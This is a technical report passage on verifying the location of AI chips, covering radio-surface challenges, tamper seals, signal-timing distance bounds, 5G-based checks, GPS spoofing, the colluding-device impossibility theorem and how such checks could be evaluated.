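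The number of paths between the surface and the receiver determines which of these cases applies. With only one path, every signal arrives from the same direction and produces the same pattern across the receiver's antennas. Any two channels then differ only by a complex factor, which the attacker can supply. In the simulations, this attacker passed as often as the honest device, whether the receiver had 4 or 32 antennas.

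With several paths, different transmitters produce different patterns. Senigagliesi and colleagues proved that an attacker with one antenna can then match the honest device's pattern perfectly only if its signals reach the surface by the same number of paths, from the same angles and with the same relative strengths. In practice, the attacker would probably have to be in almost the same place as the device. The proof assumes that the paths reach the receiver from different angles and that the receiver has at least as many antennas as there are paths. In simulations with three paths, the attacker could no longer match the pattern exactly, and adding receiving antennas made the attacker easier to detect.

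The proof doesn't cover attackers with several antennas, which the researchers left as an open problem. But the algebra suggests that an attacker with three antennas and three distinct paths to the surface could usually match a channel that reaches the receiver by three paths. Extra receiving antennas would not prevent this. The simulated channels represent millimetre-wave signals, which typically follow only a few strong paths. At Wi-Fi frequencies, a hall full of metal racks probably has many more paths, so an attacker would need more antennas there. A designer could also avoid the worst case by not giving the anchor a clear, dominant path to the surface.

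### Checking reports from the chip's module

If the module measures the channel and reports the result, the verifier has to detect false reports instead of false signals. Liu and colleagues designed SecCSI for this purpose. An access point sends four training signals and changes a surface between them without telling the devices that measure the channel. With one antenna at each end and all the surface's elements set alike, an honest report in round $i$ is

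$$f_i = h + \varphi_i r$$

where $h$ is the channel without the surface, $r$ is the path by way of the surface and $\varphi_i$ is the reflection that the access point has chosen. It reverses the reflection in the second round, so that $\varphi_2 = -\varphi_1$. It then chooses a different reflection for the third round and reverses that one in the fourth. Subtracting the reports in pairs removes $h$, so honest reports satisfy

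$$\frac{f_1-f_2}{\varphi_1} = \frac{f_3-f_4}{\varphi_3} = 2r$$

If $h$ is 1, $r$ is 0.2, $\varphi_1$ is 1 and $\varphi_3$ is j, the honest reports are 1.2, 0.8, 1 + 0.2j and 1 − 0.2j, and both fractions equal 0.4. A module that invents its reports without knowing the reflections will almost certainly break this equality. The average of the first two reports is 1, so the verifier still learns the ordinary channel.

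A module can pass the equality test by sending the same old report four times, because both differences are then zero and the fractions agree. SecCSI's second test, meant for forgers who distort all four reports in the same way, gives no valid result here because it divides by one of those differences. A location check should therefore also require the reports to change by about the amount recorded at enrolment. Liu and colleagues point out that the equality test also misses forgery when every device multiplies its reports by the same number, which they fix by including a report that the access point can trust.

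Liu and colleagues simulated SecCSI with four antennas at each end and inaccurate channel estimates. It detected more than 95% of forgeries with a threshold of 1.3 or less, and its false-alarm rate was below 25% with a threshold above 1.4. These two results are for different thresholds, and even a 25% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a check that runs every day. There were no false alarms with perfect channel estimates, so better measurement would reduce them.

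The hardware test shows less than the simulation. The researchers used software-defined radios in a chamber without reflections, and rotated a steel plate in place of the surface. They created the forgeries by altering genuine measurements on a computer. The test confirms that the subtraction works with real signals, but it doesn't show how well SecCSI would work in a building.

SecCSI also assumes that the channel stays constant during the four rounds and that the devices don't know about the surface. A chip operator would soon notice a panel on the wall of its own hall. The verifier could instead put a small surface inside the anchor's sealed housing, close to the antenna. The operator would still know it might be there, but would find it harder to measure or cover.

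### Contests between two surfaces

The operator can install a surface too. Staat and colleagues tested what happens when attacker and defender each have one, although they did not test location checks. In a jamming test, the attacker's surface reduced the power needed to block a Wi-Fi link by about 6 dB. When the defender adjusted its own surface in response, the power needed rose by about 20 dB, to about 14 dB more than if neither side had used a surface.

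The defender lost in other tests. A system called Protego uses a surface to scramble the signal that an eavesdropper receives. The eavesdropper misread 76.4% of the symbols, which is no better than guessing among four possibilities. When it placed a surface of its own next to its antenna, it misread only 0.1%. Protego had switched between only four configurations, so a single configuration of the eavesdropper's surface could compensate for all of them.

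IRShield, which hides people's movements from someone measuring Wi-Fi signals outside the room, was harder to defeat because it keeps generating new random configurations for its reflecting surface. An attacker's own surface still raised the motion detection rate from 45% to 86% under some conditions. IRShield concealed much of the movement when its surface faced the attacker, but failed almost completely when it faced away. A verifier should likewise draw from a very large set of configurations and position its panel so that it strongly affects the anchor's measurement.

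The attackers in these contests wanted to remove the changes the other surface made. A chip operator who did the same would fail the check, since the verifier expects those changes. To pass from the wrong position, the operator would need a surface that corrects the channel differently for each secret configuration. The contests are therefore better evidence that operators could sabotage honest checks than that they could forge a location.

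They also suggest that a constantly changing surface makes it harder for the operator to learn how its own surface affects the channel, because each side's changes act as noise in the other's measurements. In one contest where both surfaces adapted at the same time, one surface's measurements indicated that it could weaken the signal by 2.5 dB, but the signal grew about 2.5 dB stronger. When both sides used the same algorithm at the same speed, the surface that weakened the signal won, but the one that strengthened it won if it adapted faster. A verifier's surface should therefore be able to change faster than the operator's can respond.

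### Sealing the radio to the server

None of these defences shows that the radio module is still attached to the GPU. Radio measurements inside the server can help the verifier check this. Anti-Tamper Radio, which Staat and colleagues introduced in 2022, places two antennas inside a device's case and compares the radio channel between them with a trusted reference. Opening the case or pushing something into it changes the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original system protected an entire 19-inch server under realistic conditions and could detect needles less than a millimetre thick. However, the system used 7 GHz of bandwidth, which may conflict with radio regulations and interfere with other equipment.

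Shaygan Tabar and colleagues added a surface with 64 elements and tried to use less bandwidth. They tested the system on a working desktop computer in a 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm case. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick 20 mm deep through each of 250 holes in the lid. With the full 7 GHz of bandwidth, the system detected the needle at every hole. With 20 MHz, it missed 77.2% of the insertions at one of the better frequencies.

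The needle disturbs different frequencies depending on where it enters, so a measurement over a narrow band often misses the change. Changing the surface's configuration can partly compensate. Across 50 random configurations, the share of needles missed at one frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The researchers then looked for a configuration that made the signal between the antennas as weak as possible, which they could do without knowing where a needle might enter. In such a configuration, many reflections cancel one another, and a small disturbance disrupts the cancellation. The resulting miss rates were near the low end of the random range.

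Fans are a more serious problem for a server, because their blades also change the channel. The next table shows results for a 20 MHz band at 5.31 GHz. "Original" means the researchers set the alarm threshold with the fan off, and "reset" means they set it again with the fan running.

| Surface configuration | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | Off | Original | 0% | 23.8% |
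| Random (average) | On | Original | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random (average) | On | Reset | 0% | 77.0% |
| Optimised | Off | Original | 0% | 24.8% |
| Optimised | On | Original | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Optimised | On | Reset | 0% | 22.8% |

For the optimised rows, the researchers searched for a configuration in which the running fan changed the signal as little as possible. This nearly eliminated the fan's effect, but the system still missed needles in much the same places. The false-alarm column shows zeros because the researchers set each threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle. A later measurement without a needle could still exceed the threshold and cause a false alarm.

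An attacker could also try to hide an intrusion by sending a signal that cancels its effect on the measurement. The attacker might learn that effect by building a copy of the computer. When Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this with their measured data, the cancelling signal brought the readings close to normal, and the system would probably have missed the needle. When they instead assumed that the attacker didn't know the surface's configuration and had to use an average cancelling signal, fewer than 10% of the insertions escaped detection at the frequencies where the surface had the most influence. The security therefore depends on keeping the configuration secret rather than on the computer being hard to copy.

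### From needles to GPUs

To use this as a seal, a manufacturer could put the antennas, the surface and the location radio inside the GPU server and record the reference measurements before sale. If the seal detected an intrusion, its controller could erase the key used to sign location messages. The operator could then leave a working radio behind only by removing it without triggering the seal. The seal would also make it riskier to open the server and extract the chip's key.

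Removing a GPU with its large metal heat sink should change the channel far more than a thin needle does. A seal against removal could therefore use a less sensitive threshold and raise fewer false alarms, but it would protect less against fine probes. The designer would have to measure both effects in an actual GPU server, which has stronger fans and a wider temperature range than a desktop computer. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues list temperature, humidity and ageing as future work.

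False alarms are disruptive if each one erases a key. If the seal measures once a minute with the table's 2.4% false-alarm rate, and errors are independent, it would raise about 35 false alarms a day. The controller could wait for several alarms in a row before erasing the key, or report an alarm to the verifier without erasing anything. But reporting works only if the verifier also treats missing reports as suspicious.

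Maintenance and power also complicate the design. Technicians have to open servers to replace parts, so the verifier needs a way to authorise the work and take a new reference measurement afterwards, and the operator could abuse that procedure. An unplugged server can't measure anything without a battery. It could compare its channel with the reference when power returns, but an operator who had put everything back accurately might still pass the check. The laboratory system wasn't self-contained, since the measuring instrument and the surface's controller were outside the case.

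A seal doesn't stop an operator from shipping the whole server and relaying its messages through an antenna at the approved site.

### Inspecting a whole room

Verifiers can apply the same principle to a room. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), published in Nature Communications, Tobisch and co-authors used radio waves and movable mirrors to check from a distance that a room was unchanged. Each arrangement of the mirrors gives the room a different radio response. A verifier can record many responses during a trusted visit and later ask for one at random. Someone who had changed the room would then have to reproduce the original room's response.

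The inspected party controls the room, as a chip operator does, and can see how the mirrors are arranged. The verifier therefore can't rely on keeping the arrangement secret during the check. The check works only if the operator can't predict the response to an arrangement it hasn't measured. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest using reconfigurable surfaces for such protocols, but say researchers first need to find out whether the responses would be hard enough to predict.

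An ordinary surface may well fail that test. With 64 two-state elements it has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ configurations, but if the elements' contributions add up, every response can be predicted from 65 complex numbers for each frequency and antenna pair, one for the paths that avoid the surface and one for each element. Challenge-response authentication depends on this regularity, since the anchor uses it to calculate the expected channel. Interactions between neighbouring elements make prediction harder, but the neural network in the physical deepfakes study learned those too. Mirrors in a metal room might be less predictable because waves can bounce from one mirror to another many times, so each mirror's effect depends on the positions of the others.

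If the operator can record past challenges, the verifier should use each mirror arrangement only once. Hourly checks over five years would require 43,800 recorded responses. If moving the mirrors and taking a measurement took 10 seconds each time, the trusted visit would last about five days. The operator could then spend months collecting measurements of its own, unless the verifier also controlled the mirrors and the measuring antennas.

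A working data hall is also harder to inspect than a room where nothing is supposed to happen. The verifier could stop work during a check, take new reference measurements after each authorised change, or apply the method only to a locked section of the hall.

A check that the room is unchanged could also miss chip smuggling. Radio waves barely penetrate a closed metal case, so the room's response depends mainly on the outside of the servers. If an operator removed the GPUs between checks and put the empty cases back in exactly the same positions, the room might pass. Continuous monitoring or a seal inside each server would make this much harder. A data centre built into a shipping container, like a rack with its own anchors, could also be moved across a border with its mirrors and antennas in place and still pass.

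## Checking location by signal travel time

An operator can make a signal stronger or weaker and change its echoes in almost any way. It can also delay a reply for as long as it likes, but it can't answer an unpredictable challenge before the challenge arrives, and no signal travels faster than light. A timing check therefore gives an upper limit on the distance to the device that answers, even if the operator owns every cable, wall and antenna on the site.

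### From a delay to a distance

Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, name distance bounding as the main technique. If a challenge and its reply take a time $t$ in total, of which the device needs $t_p$ to prepare the reply, its distance is at most

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t-t_p)}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. One microsecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 metres. In a chip check, the reply must also depend on the chip's secret key, or any device near the verifier could answer.

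The allowance for processing time, $t_p$, is a weak point. If the verifier subtracts a millisecond and the operator does the processing instantly, the true distance can exceed the calculated limit by 150 kilometres. A cautious verifier therefore subtracts nothing and accepts a looser limit.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the network may have been busy or the operator may have delayed the reply. Timing is therefore best suited to proving that a chip is within some maximum distance. If everywhere within that distance is permitted territory, the chip is in permitted territory.

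### How slow honest replies help a relay

Honest replies don't all take the same time, so the verifier needs a threshold $T$ that nearly all of them meet. Let $T_{\min}$ be the time of the fastest honest reply. An operator who has moved the chip can leave an antenna at the approved site and connect it to the chip by optical fibre. Light travels through fibre at a speed $c_f$ of about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a relay of length $d$ adds $2d/c_f$ to the round trip. The reply can still pass if $T_{\min} + 2d/c_f \le T$, so the longest relay that the operator can hide is

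$$d_{\text{hide}} = \frac{c_f\,(T-T_{\min})}{2}$$

Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply time, $T_{\min}$, and the threshold, $T$, allows about 100 kilometres of fibre to go undetected. Rajaraman and colleagues use this formula in 5G CATS, their November 2026 design for a chip that proves its location over a 5G mobile network. Most of their design is meant to reduce $T - T_{\min}$.

### The 5G CATS design

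In 5G CATS, the GPU package contains the 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock that can stop computation. The timed signal never passes through the server's operating system, circuit board or network card, all of which would add variable delays. A carrier, not the operator, runs the approved site's base station, and the verifier knows the station's location.

The chip and the verifier first agree on a session key. Each check then works as follows:

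1. At a random moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number to the chip through the base station.
2. The chip encrypts and authenticates its reply with the session key. The reply includes the chip's identity, a packet number that increases with every round, and the identity of the cell that is serving the chip.
3. The verifier checks the authentication and the packet number, which rules out forged and recorded replies.
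4. It compares the reported cell with the carrier's own record of where the chip is connected. If the cell has changed, it also checks the base station's estimate of the radio distance against the size of the cell.
5. It accepts the round only if the round-trip time is also within $T$. The chip then receives permission to keep computing for a short period.

The verifier keeps a recent copy of the carrier's record and checks it after the reply arrives, so step 4 doesn't lengthen the timed exchange. Because of this check, an operator with an imitation base station abroad still has to relay the chip's traffic through the real one, which takes time.

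Most of the delay in a 5G network is unrelated to distance. Before a phone or chip can send data, it has to wait for a time slot reserved for devices, ask the base station for permission and receive a grant. In the ordinary 5G configuration that the researchers tested, a device can transmit once every 10 milliseconds. 5G CATS uses a service called Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communication (URLLC), with shorter slots and a chance to transmit every 1.25 milliseconds.

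### Relays of 260, 300 and 2,000 kilometres

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated both configurations with 20 versions of a cell and 1,000 checks in each. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass.

| Result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median honest round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest round trip | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Threshold $T$ | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
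| Spread $T-T_{\min}$ | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Longest hidden relay according to the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every simulated reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

For 5G CATS, the formula gives $200 \times 2.60/2 = 260$ kilometres. This agrees with the simulation, which tested relays only at certain lengths. At 250 kilometres, 98.8% of replies arrived too late and only the fastest passed. At 300 kilometres, none passed.

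The two figures for ordinary 5G are much further apart. The formula's 3,928 kilometres depends on the two fastest of 20,000 honest replies. Setting $T_{\min}$ to the 1st percentile of reply times instead reduces the spread to 29.15 milliseconds and the relay distance to 2,915 kilometres. The rest of the gap probably comes from the transmission schedule. The formula assumes that a relay's delay adds directly to the round trip, but a delayed reply may still catch the transmission slot it would have used without the relay, or miss it and wait for a later one. A relay of 750 kilometres added less than 1 millisecond to the median, although the fibre alone takes 7.5 milliseconds. A relay of 2,000 kilometres added 21.7 milliseconds, slightly more than the fibre's 20.

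Shorter relay distances are the most worrying for a verifier who relies on ordinary 5G. The check rejected only 0.4% of replies relayed over 1,000 kilometres, and 51% of those relayed over 1,500 kilometres.

5G CATS also often misses short relays. It rejected 27% of relayed replies at 150 kilometres and 1% at 50 kilometres. An operator with a chip in Kaliningrad and an antenna in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres away, would therefore pass most individual checks. Repeated checks could still expose the relay as failed checks accumulated.

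The carrier chooses the slot length, and increasing it from 0.25 to 1 millisecond raises the formula's relay length from 260 to 973 kilometres. Neither the chip nor the verifier can correct for this. A longer cable between the verifier and the carrier's network matters much less, because it delays all replies by about the same amount. Adding 1,000 kilometres of cable raised the threshold to 15.95 milliseconds but left the spread at 2.62 milliseconds.

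### Relays that skip the radio schedule

The 260-kilometre estimate assumes that relayed messages follow the same radio schedule as honest ones. Rajaraman and colleagues also considered an ideal attacker whose reply travels at the speed of light with no other delay. Light can travel 857 kilometres and back in 5.72 milliseconds, so against this attacker the threshold rules out only devices farther away than that.

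An operator might come close to that ideal by taking the challenge from the cable before it reaches the base station and returning the answer the same way, while a slower relay keeps the chip connected to the cell. The researchers assume the operator controls this cable, but their relay simulations add delay only on the chip's side of the radio link. Encrypting the traffic between the base station and the carrier's network with keys the operator can't reach should prevent this attack.

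The verifier's distance from the chip affects whether it can detect the ideal attacker. An attacker 3,000 kilometres from the verifier can answer in 20 milliseconds. With 5G CATS, the verifier can be up to 1,410 kilometres from an honest chip before the threshold reaches that time. Ordinary 5G fails even if the verifier is next to the carrier's equipment, because its threshold is already 56.40 milliseconds. PowerCATS, an earlier design that times signals sent over power lines, allows 291 to 619 kilometres according to its published model. That model leaves out queuing, so the comparison is rough.

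### What the simulations leave out

All these figures come from simulations, and nobody has reported building the chip. Each simulated cell had no other traffic and served one chip, 300 metres from the base station and in its line of sight. A real cell might serve thousands of chips behind metal racks. The researchers don't know how many chips one cell could check, or how often the checks would have to interrupt other traffic.

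The simulator also lacked two URLLC features that the design relies on. One reserves transmission time in advance, so the chip needn't request permission to transmit, and the other divides slots into smaller pieces. In a trace of 20 rounds, the request for permission accounted for 2.27 of the median 3.65 milliseconds, so a real URLLC cell might be considerably faster. But the simulation also assumed perfect beam steering and control messages, which probably made its replies too fast. Rajaraman and colleagues say their results are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the performance of a real cell.

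The simulation also omitted the comparison with the carrier's records, in which a late notification could delay the discovery that a chip had changed cells. A relay that forwarded the raw radio signal would change the base station's distance estimate, which the simulated relay did not. Checking that estimate might catch such a relay, but this too is untested.

### Timing over the internet

A verifier can apply the same principle without a radio by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places, called landmarks. IAPS illustrated this with measured delays between data centres and a landmark in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way. Light in fibre travels 933 kilometres in that time, so a chip with this delay could be no farther than that from Osaka, and IAPS concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds,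 which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, so a chip with that delay could be in China and an investigator should check further.

The first conclusion depends on the assumed signal speed. A radio or laser link through air or space can be about one and a half times as fast as fibre. At the speed of light, the limit for the Tokyo chip becomes 1,400 kilometres, just enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS noted that no operator could defeat a check based on this limit, but that chips whose locations were reported truthfully would often fail it too, perhaps more than half the time.

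Internet routes also add far more delay to a signal's travel time than a URLLC cell does. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Messages take indirect routes and wait at busy equipment. An operator can avoid much of this delay by leasing dark fibre, spare cable capacity not shared with other users.

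Fibre laid in a straight line from Osaka to Shanghai would carry a message in about 7 milliseconds, compared with the 24.24 milliseconds that IAPS measured on existing routes. If a verifier accepts any travel time under 10 milliseconds so that slow chips in Japan can pass, a chip in Shanghai might also pass by using a fast private link. IAPS estimated that a strand of dark fibre from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. An operator with a large cluster could probably afford that, and one that already leased a line would pay almost nothing extra.

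Landmarks close to the chips reduce the problem. An approved site is well covered if the nearest forbidden territory is farther away than the distance limit. By this rule, IAPS expected several landmarks to be enough for all of North America, while a major city in East Asia might need its own. It estimated that a few dozen would cover the world, at about $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. The operator shouldn't be able to reach the landmarks. IAPS cites Jiang and colleagues (2021), in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

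Some internet methods are more precise, but they estimate a position instead of setting an upper limit on distance. Recent algorithms have a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. An operator can distort these estimates by adding delays. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues (2010) moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. With a strict upper limit, added delay only makes the chip more likely to fail the check.

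Internet timing is more practical for showing that a chip is outside a country well over 1,000 kilometres away, because it needs only software and servers. 5G CATS could reduce that distance to a few hundred kilometres, but only for new chips at sites with their own specialised cell.

### Why satellite positioning is easier to fake

Satellite positioning also measures travel time, but only in one direction. The receiver compares the time at which each satellite sent its signal with the time at which the signal arrived. Its own clock is wrong by an unknown amount $b$, so the measured distance to satellite $i$ is

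$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{s}_i\rVert + c\,b$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position and $\mathbf{s}_i$ the satellite's. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and $b$.

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and their structure is public, so a transmitter near the receiver can imitate several satellites and choose their relative delays. The receiver then calculates whatever position the transmitter's owner wants. IAPS describes a 2013 demonstration in which University of Texas at Austin researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it.

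As with forged Wi-Fi beacons, a signature on the chip's report doesn't help. Kent (2010), in *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, points out that a GPS reading is unreliable when an adversary controls the device's surroundings, even if the device's connection to the verifier is secure.

Galileo, the European satellite system, offers a partial remedy. Its satellites add an authentication code to the navigation data, which give their orbits and clock corrections, and publish the key for that code about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then checks the code. By the time the key is public, the receiver no longer accepts new data authenticated with it, so an operator cannot use it to forge navigation data. This protection works only if the receiver's clock is already accurate to within the delay.

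It doesn't prevent an operator from re-broadcasting genuine signals. Suppose an antenna at the approved site, at position $\mathbf{a}$, collects the signals and sends them to a chip abroad with an extra delay $\tau$. The chip measures

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{s}_i\rVert + c\,(b+\tau)$$

If satellite signals are relayed to the chip from an antenna elsewhere, the chip calculates the antenna's position and treats the relay delay as part of its clock error. All the authentication codes are still valid. An operator who could separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount could make the chip calculate a chosen position where the operator had no antenna. IAPS warned that encrypted military signals might also be vulnerable to replay, and those signals aren't available for commercial chips anyway.

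A trustworthy clock inside the chip could reveal $\tau$. The signals take 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, but a clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by 86 milliseconds a day. The verifier would have to correct the clock often, through a channel that the operator couldn't delay unnoticed, so measuring a round trip is simpler.

### Two-way timing with satellites

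A satellite that sends the challenge and times the reply acts as an anchor that the operator can't move. IAPS mentioned this possibility, with dedicated satellite dishes at data centres, but as of 2024 it knew of no working system.

A satellite directly overhead can measure a chip's height well but its position on the ground poorly. Suppose the satellite is 600 kilometres up and the threshold leaves 1 millisecond of slack, equal to 150 kilometres of one-way distance. The chip could then be up to 750 kilometres from the satellite, which puts it up to $\sqrt{750^2-600^2} = 450$ kilometres from the point directly below the satellite, ignoring the earth's curvature. With only a microsecond of slack, that ground distance shrinks to about 13 kilometres. Measurements from several directions narrow the area further.

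Mobile network standards already include a related check. A satellite cell can cover parts of several countries, so the network must determine which country's rules apply to a phone without relying on the phone's own GPS report. The standards body 3GPP therefore added network-verified location, which compares the reported position with round-trip times measured as the satellite moves. It is meant to confirm the position to within about 5 to 10 kilometres.

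The calculation normally includes the phone's report of the time between receiving a signal and sending one. A device can falsify that report, so a chip check would need a radio that the operator can't alter, or would have to leave out the report, which would give a looser limit. A radio in a data hall would usually also need a cable to an antenna outside. The operator could extend that cable, and each kilometre of fibre would add only 10 microseconds.

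### Several anchors and one device

One anchor shows only that the chip is within a certain distance. With three anchors, the verifier can confirm a position inside the triangle they form. Suppose the chip claims to be at a point $Q$ in the triangle but is really at $P$. At least one anchor must be closer to $Q$ than to $P$. Otherwise every point in the triangle would be at least as close to $P$ as to $Q$, which is impossible for $Q$ itself. To support the false claim, the chip would have to answer that anchor faster than light allows.

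This reasoning works for a single device. The operator might instead place a separate device near each anchor, and each device could delay its replies so that the anchor measures the expected distance.

### The theorem on colluding devices

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009), in *Position Based Cryptography*, proved that no classical protocol (one without quantum signals) can prevent this if a device's position is its only credential. In their standard model, the verifiers have a private channel and can send any messages at any times, but a dishonest device could have any secret that the honest one has. The result holds even if the attackers can't break any encryption.

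In the proof, Chandran and colleagues construct an explicit attack. They draw a sphere around the claimed position $P$, small enough that every anchor lies outside it, and place a colluding device at each point where a straight line from an anchor to $P$ crosses the sphere. A signal takes time $\alpha$ to travel from the sphere to $P$.

1. Each colluder receives its own anchor's messages a time $\alpha$ before they would have reached $P$.
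2. It forwards each message to all the colluders, including itself, with just enough delay that they all receive it $2\alpha$ after it crossed the sphere. This is always possible, because no two points on a sphere are farther apart than its diameter, which a signal crosses in $2\alpha$.
3. Every colluder now has every message exactly $\alpha$ later than an honest device at $P$ would have had it. Each runs the honest device's program with this delay and calculates the same answers.
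4. Each colluder sends the answers only to its own anchor. It is closer to that anchor than $P$ is by a travel time of $\alpha$, which makes up for the delay.

Suppose two anchors stand on opposite sides of $P$, each 300 kilometres away, and the sphere has a radius of 30 kilometres, so that $\alpha$ is 100 microseconds. A challenge from the first anchor reaches the nearer colluder after 900 microseconds and would reach $P$ after 1,000. Both colluders start working on it after 1,100 microseconds. The nearer one's reply takes 900 microseconds to return, so it arrives after 2,000, exactly when a reply from $P$ would have.

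Extra anchors don't help, because the attack needs at most one colluder per anchor. More complicated questions don't help either, since every colluder runs the honest program in full.

Researchers have tried to get around the theorem by assuming limits on the attackers. Chandran and colleagues proposed that the verifiers broadcast more random data than the attackers can store until the rest of the challenge arrives. Buhrman and colleagues considered this limit on storage hard to justify in practice. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that the security proofs had to restrict more than the attackers' memory.

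Buhrman and colleagues proved that colluders can also break any scheme that uses quantum signals if they share enough entangled particles beforehand. Without shared entanglement, spoofing is harder because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a colluder can't both keep it and forward it. Buhrman and colleagues showed that these colluders pass one round of a simple quantum protocol with a probability of at most about 0.89, so repeated rounds would expose them.

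### What a secret key changes

The attack requires every colluder to run the honest device's program. If that program uses a secret key that exists only inside one chip, the colluders can't calculate the answers. Chandran and colleagues acknowledged that tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone avoids the problem.

Kent designed a protocol that uses a key to restore the guarantee. In the protocol's simplest form, the chip sits on a line between two anchors and shares a long list of random secret bits with the verifier. The verifier uses four of these bits in each round.

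1. One anchor sends a random bit $a$ and the other sends a random bit $b$, timed so that both reach the claimed position together.
2. The chip immediately sends both anchors one of the four secret bits, the one numbered $2a+b$. It never reveals the other three.
3. The verifier checks that both anchors received the right bit at the right time.

If the operator moves the chip closer to one anchor, the other anchor's bit reaches it later, and the reply to that anchor is late. The operator can avoid the delay only by guessing the missing bit and giving the guess to the chip. Half of these guesses are wrong and make the chip release the wrong secret bit. That bit still matches the correct one half of the time, so an operator who guesses passes about three rounds in four. The probability of passing all 100 rounds is about $3\times10^{-13}$.

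The chip only has to look up a stored bit, which can be much faster than calculating a signature. A designer can also keep $t_p$ small by having the chip prepare its cryptography before the timed exchange. Even the authenticated encryption in 5G CATS takes about 10 microseconds, which is as long as a signal takes to travel through a kilometre of fibre and back.

To extend the method to three dimensions, Kent uses four stations that aren't all in one plane. Each station uses its own part of the key to obtain a distance limit, and together they can confirm any position within the tetrahedron they form.

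Kent's protocol eventually uses up its secret bits, so he replenishes them with quantum key distribution, which shares keys by exchanging quantum signals. The position check itself needs no quantum signals, so a chip could instead manage with a finite supply of secret bits. One gigabyte would last for two billion rounds. Cowperthwaite, Kent and Pitalúa-García (2023), in *Towards practical quantum position verification*, developed versions that tolerate errors and lost signals and described them as practical with current technology.

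The guarantee still depends on precise timing. If the verifier allows extra time for slow honest replies, the operator can use that time for a relay, whether or not the chip has a key. The key must also stay secret, because an operator who extracts it can copy it onto one device per anchor, and the attack in the theorem works again. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider robust protection against tampering essential for such mechanisms, potentially even against attackers with state resources.

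## Testing a check and acting on its results

Before relying on a radio location check, a verifier needs to know how often it fails honest chips and how often a determined operator gets past it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI chips, but work on other radio systems suggests how to run one:

1. Install the radios in the hall where the verifier will use them and record honest checks for several months. The recordings should cover server replacements, busy periods and changes in temperature.
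2. Use the first part of the recordings to choose the threshold, the number of retries and the rule for missing replies. Write these down and leave them alone.
3. Measure the false-alarm rate on the later recordings.
4. Let an independent team attack the check with a stated budget, time limit, level of access and knowledge of the design. Mix its attempts with honest checks, so that the people running the check can't tell which are which.
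5. Report the results separately for each class of adversary, with the cost and preparation time of each successful attack. If the designer then changes the check, start again from step 2 and let the team adapt.

### Months of honest measurements

A check that works well one day may work less well the next. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) trained an emitter-fingerprinting system on one day's signals and tested it on the following three days, with receivers that were not used in training. In one configuration, the system identified the right transmitter 68%, 70% and 65% of the time. Training with five receivers raised the average to 79%.

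Accuracy also depends on position. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) measured how well a system separates enrolled radios from a rogue one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the same rogue device, the system scored 0.58 and 0.74 at two locations and 0.96 and 0.996 at two others. An evaluator should therefore test every anchor position and report the worst result as well as the average.

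The choice of test data can also inflate a result. Public collections of drone signals typically consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments, according to *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026). If researchers divide the segments at random between training and testing, both sets contain pieces of the same recording, and a system can score well by recognising the recording instead of the drone. For a chip check, the evaluator should test on whole days and whole servers that were left out of the data used to set the threshold.

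*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of the radio system ships use to report their positions, notes that most fingerprinting studies report accuracy without a threshold that keeps working despite drift. Its method continually updates the threshold using genuine traffic, which a chip verifier can't safely do because the operator supplies the traffic. Its practice of weighting every device equally in the evaluation is worth copying, because otherwise a few chips with thousands of easy checks could dominate the average.

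Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes many checks. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent checks is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of one in a thousand, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 checks, so 3,000 honest checks without an alarm would support the claim that the rate is below one in a thousand. Checks a minute apart are far from independent, since the same racks obstruct the signal each time. Three thousand checks in two days are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over six months.

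### Random impostors and deliberate forgers

Most published error rates come from tests in which nobody tries to cheat. Researchers take signals from other devices or other places, compare them with the enrolled record and count how many pass. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) calls this a zero-effort attack, because the test measures only the risk of passing by chance.

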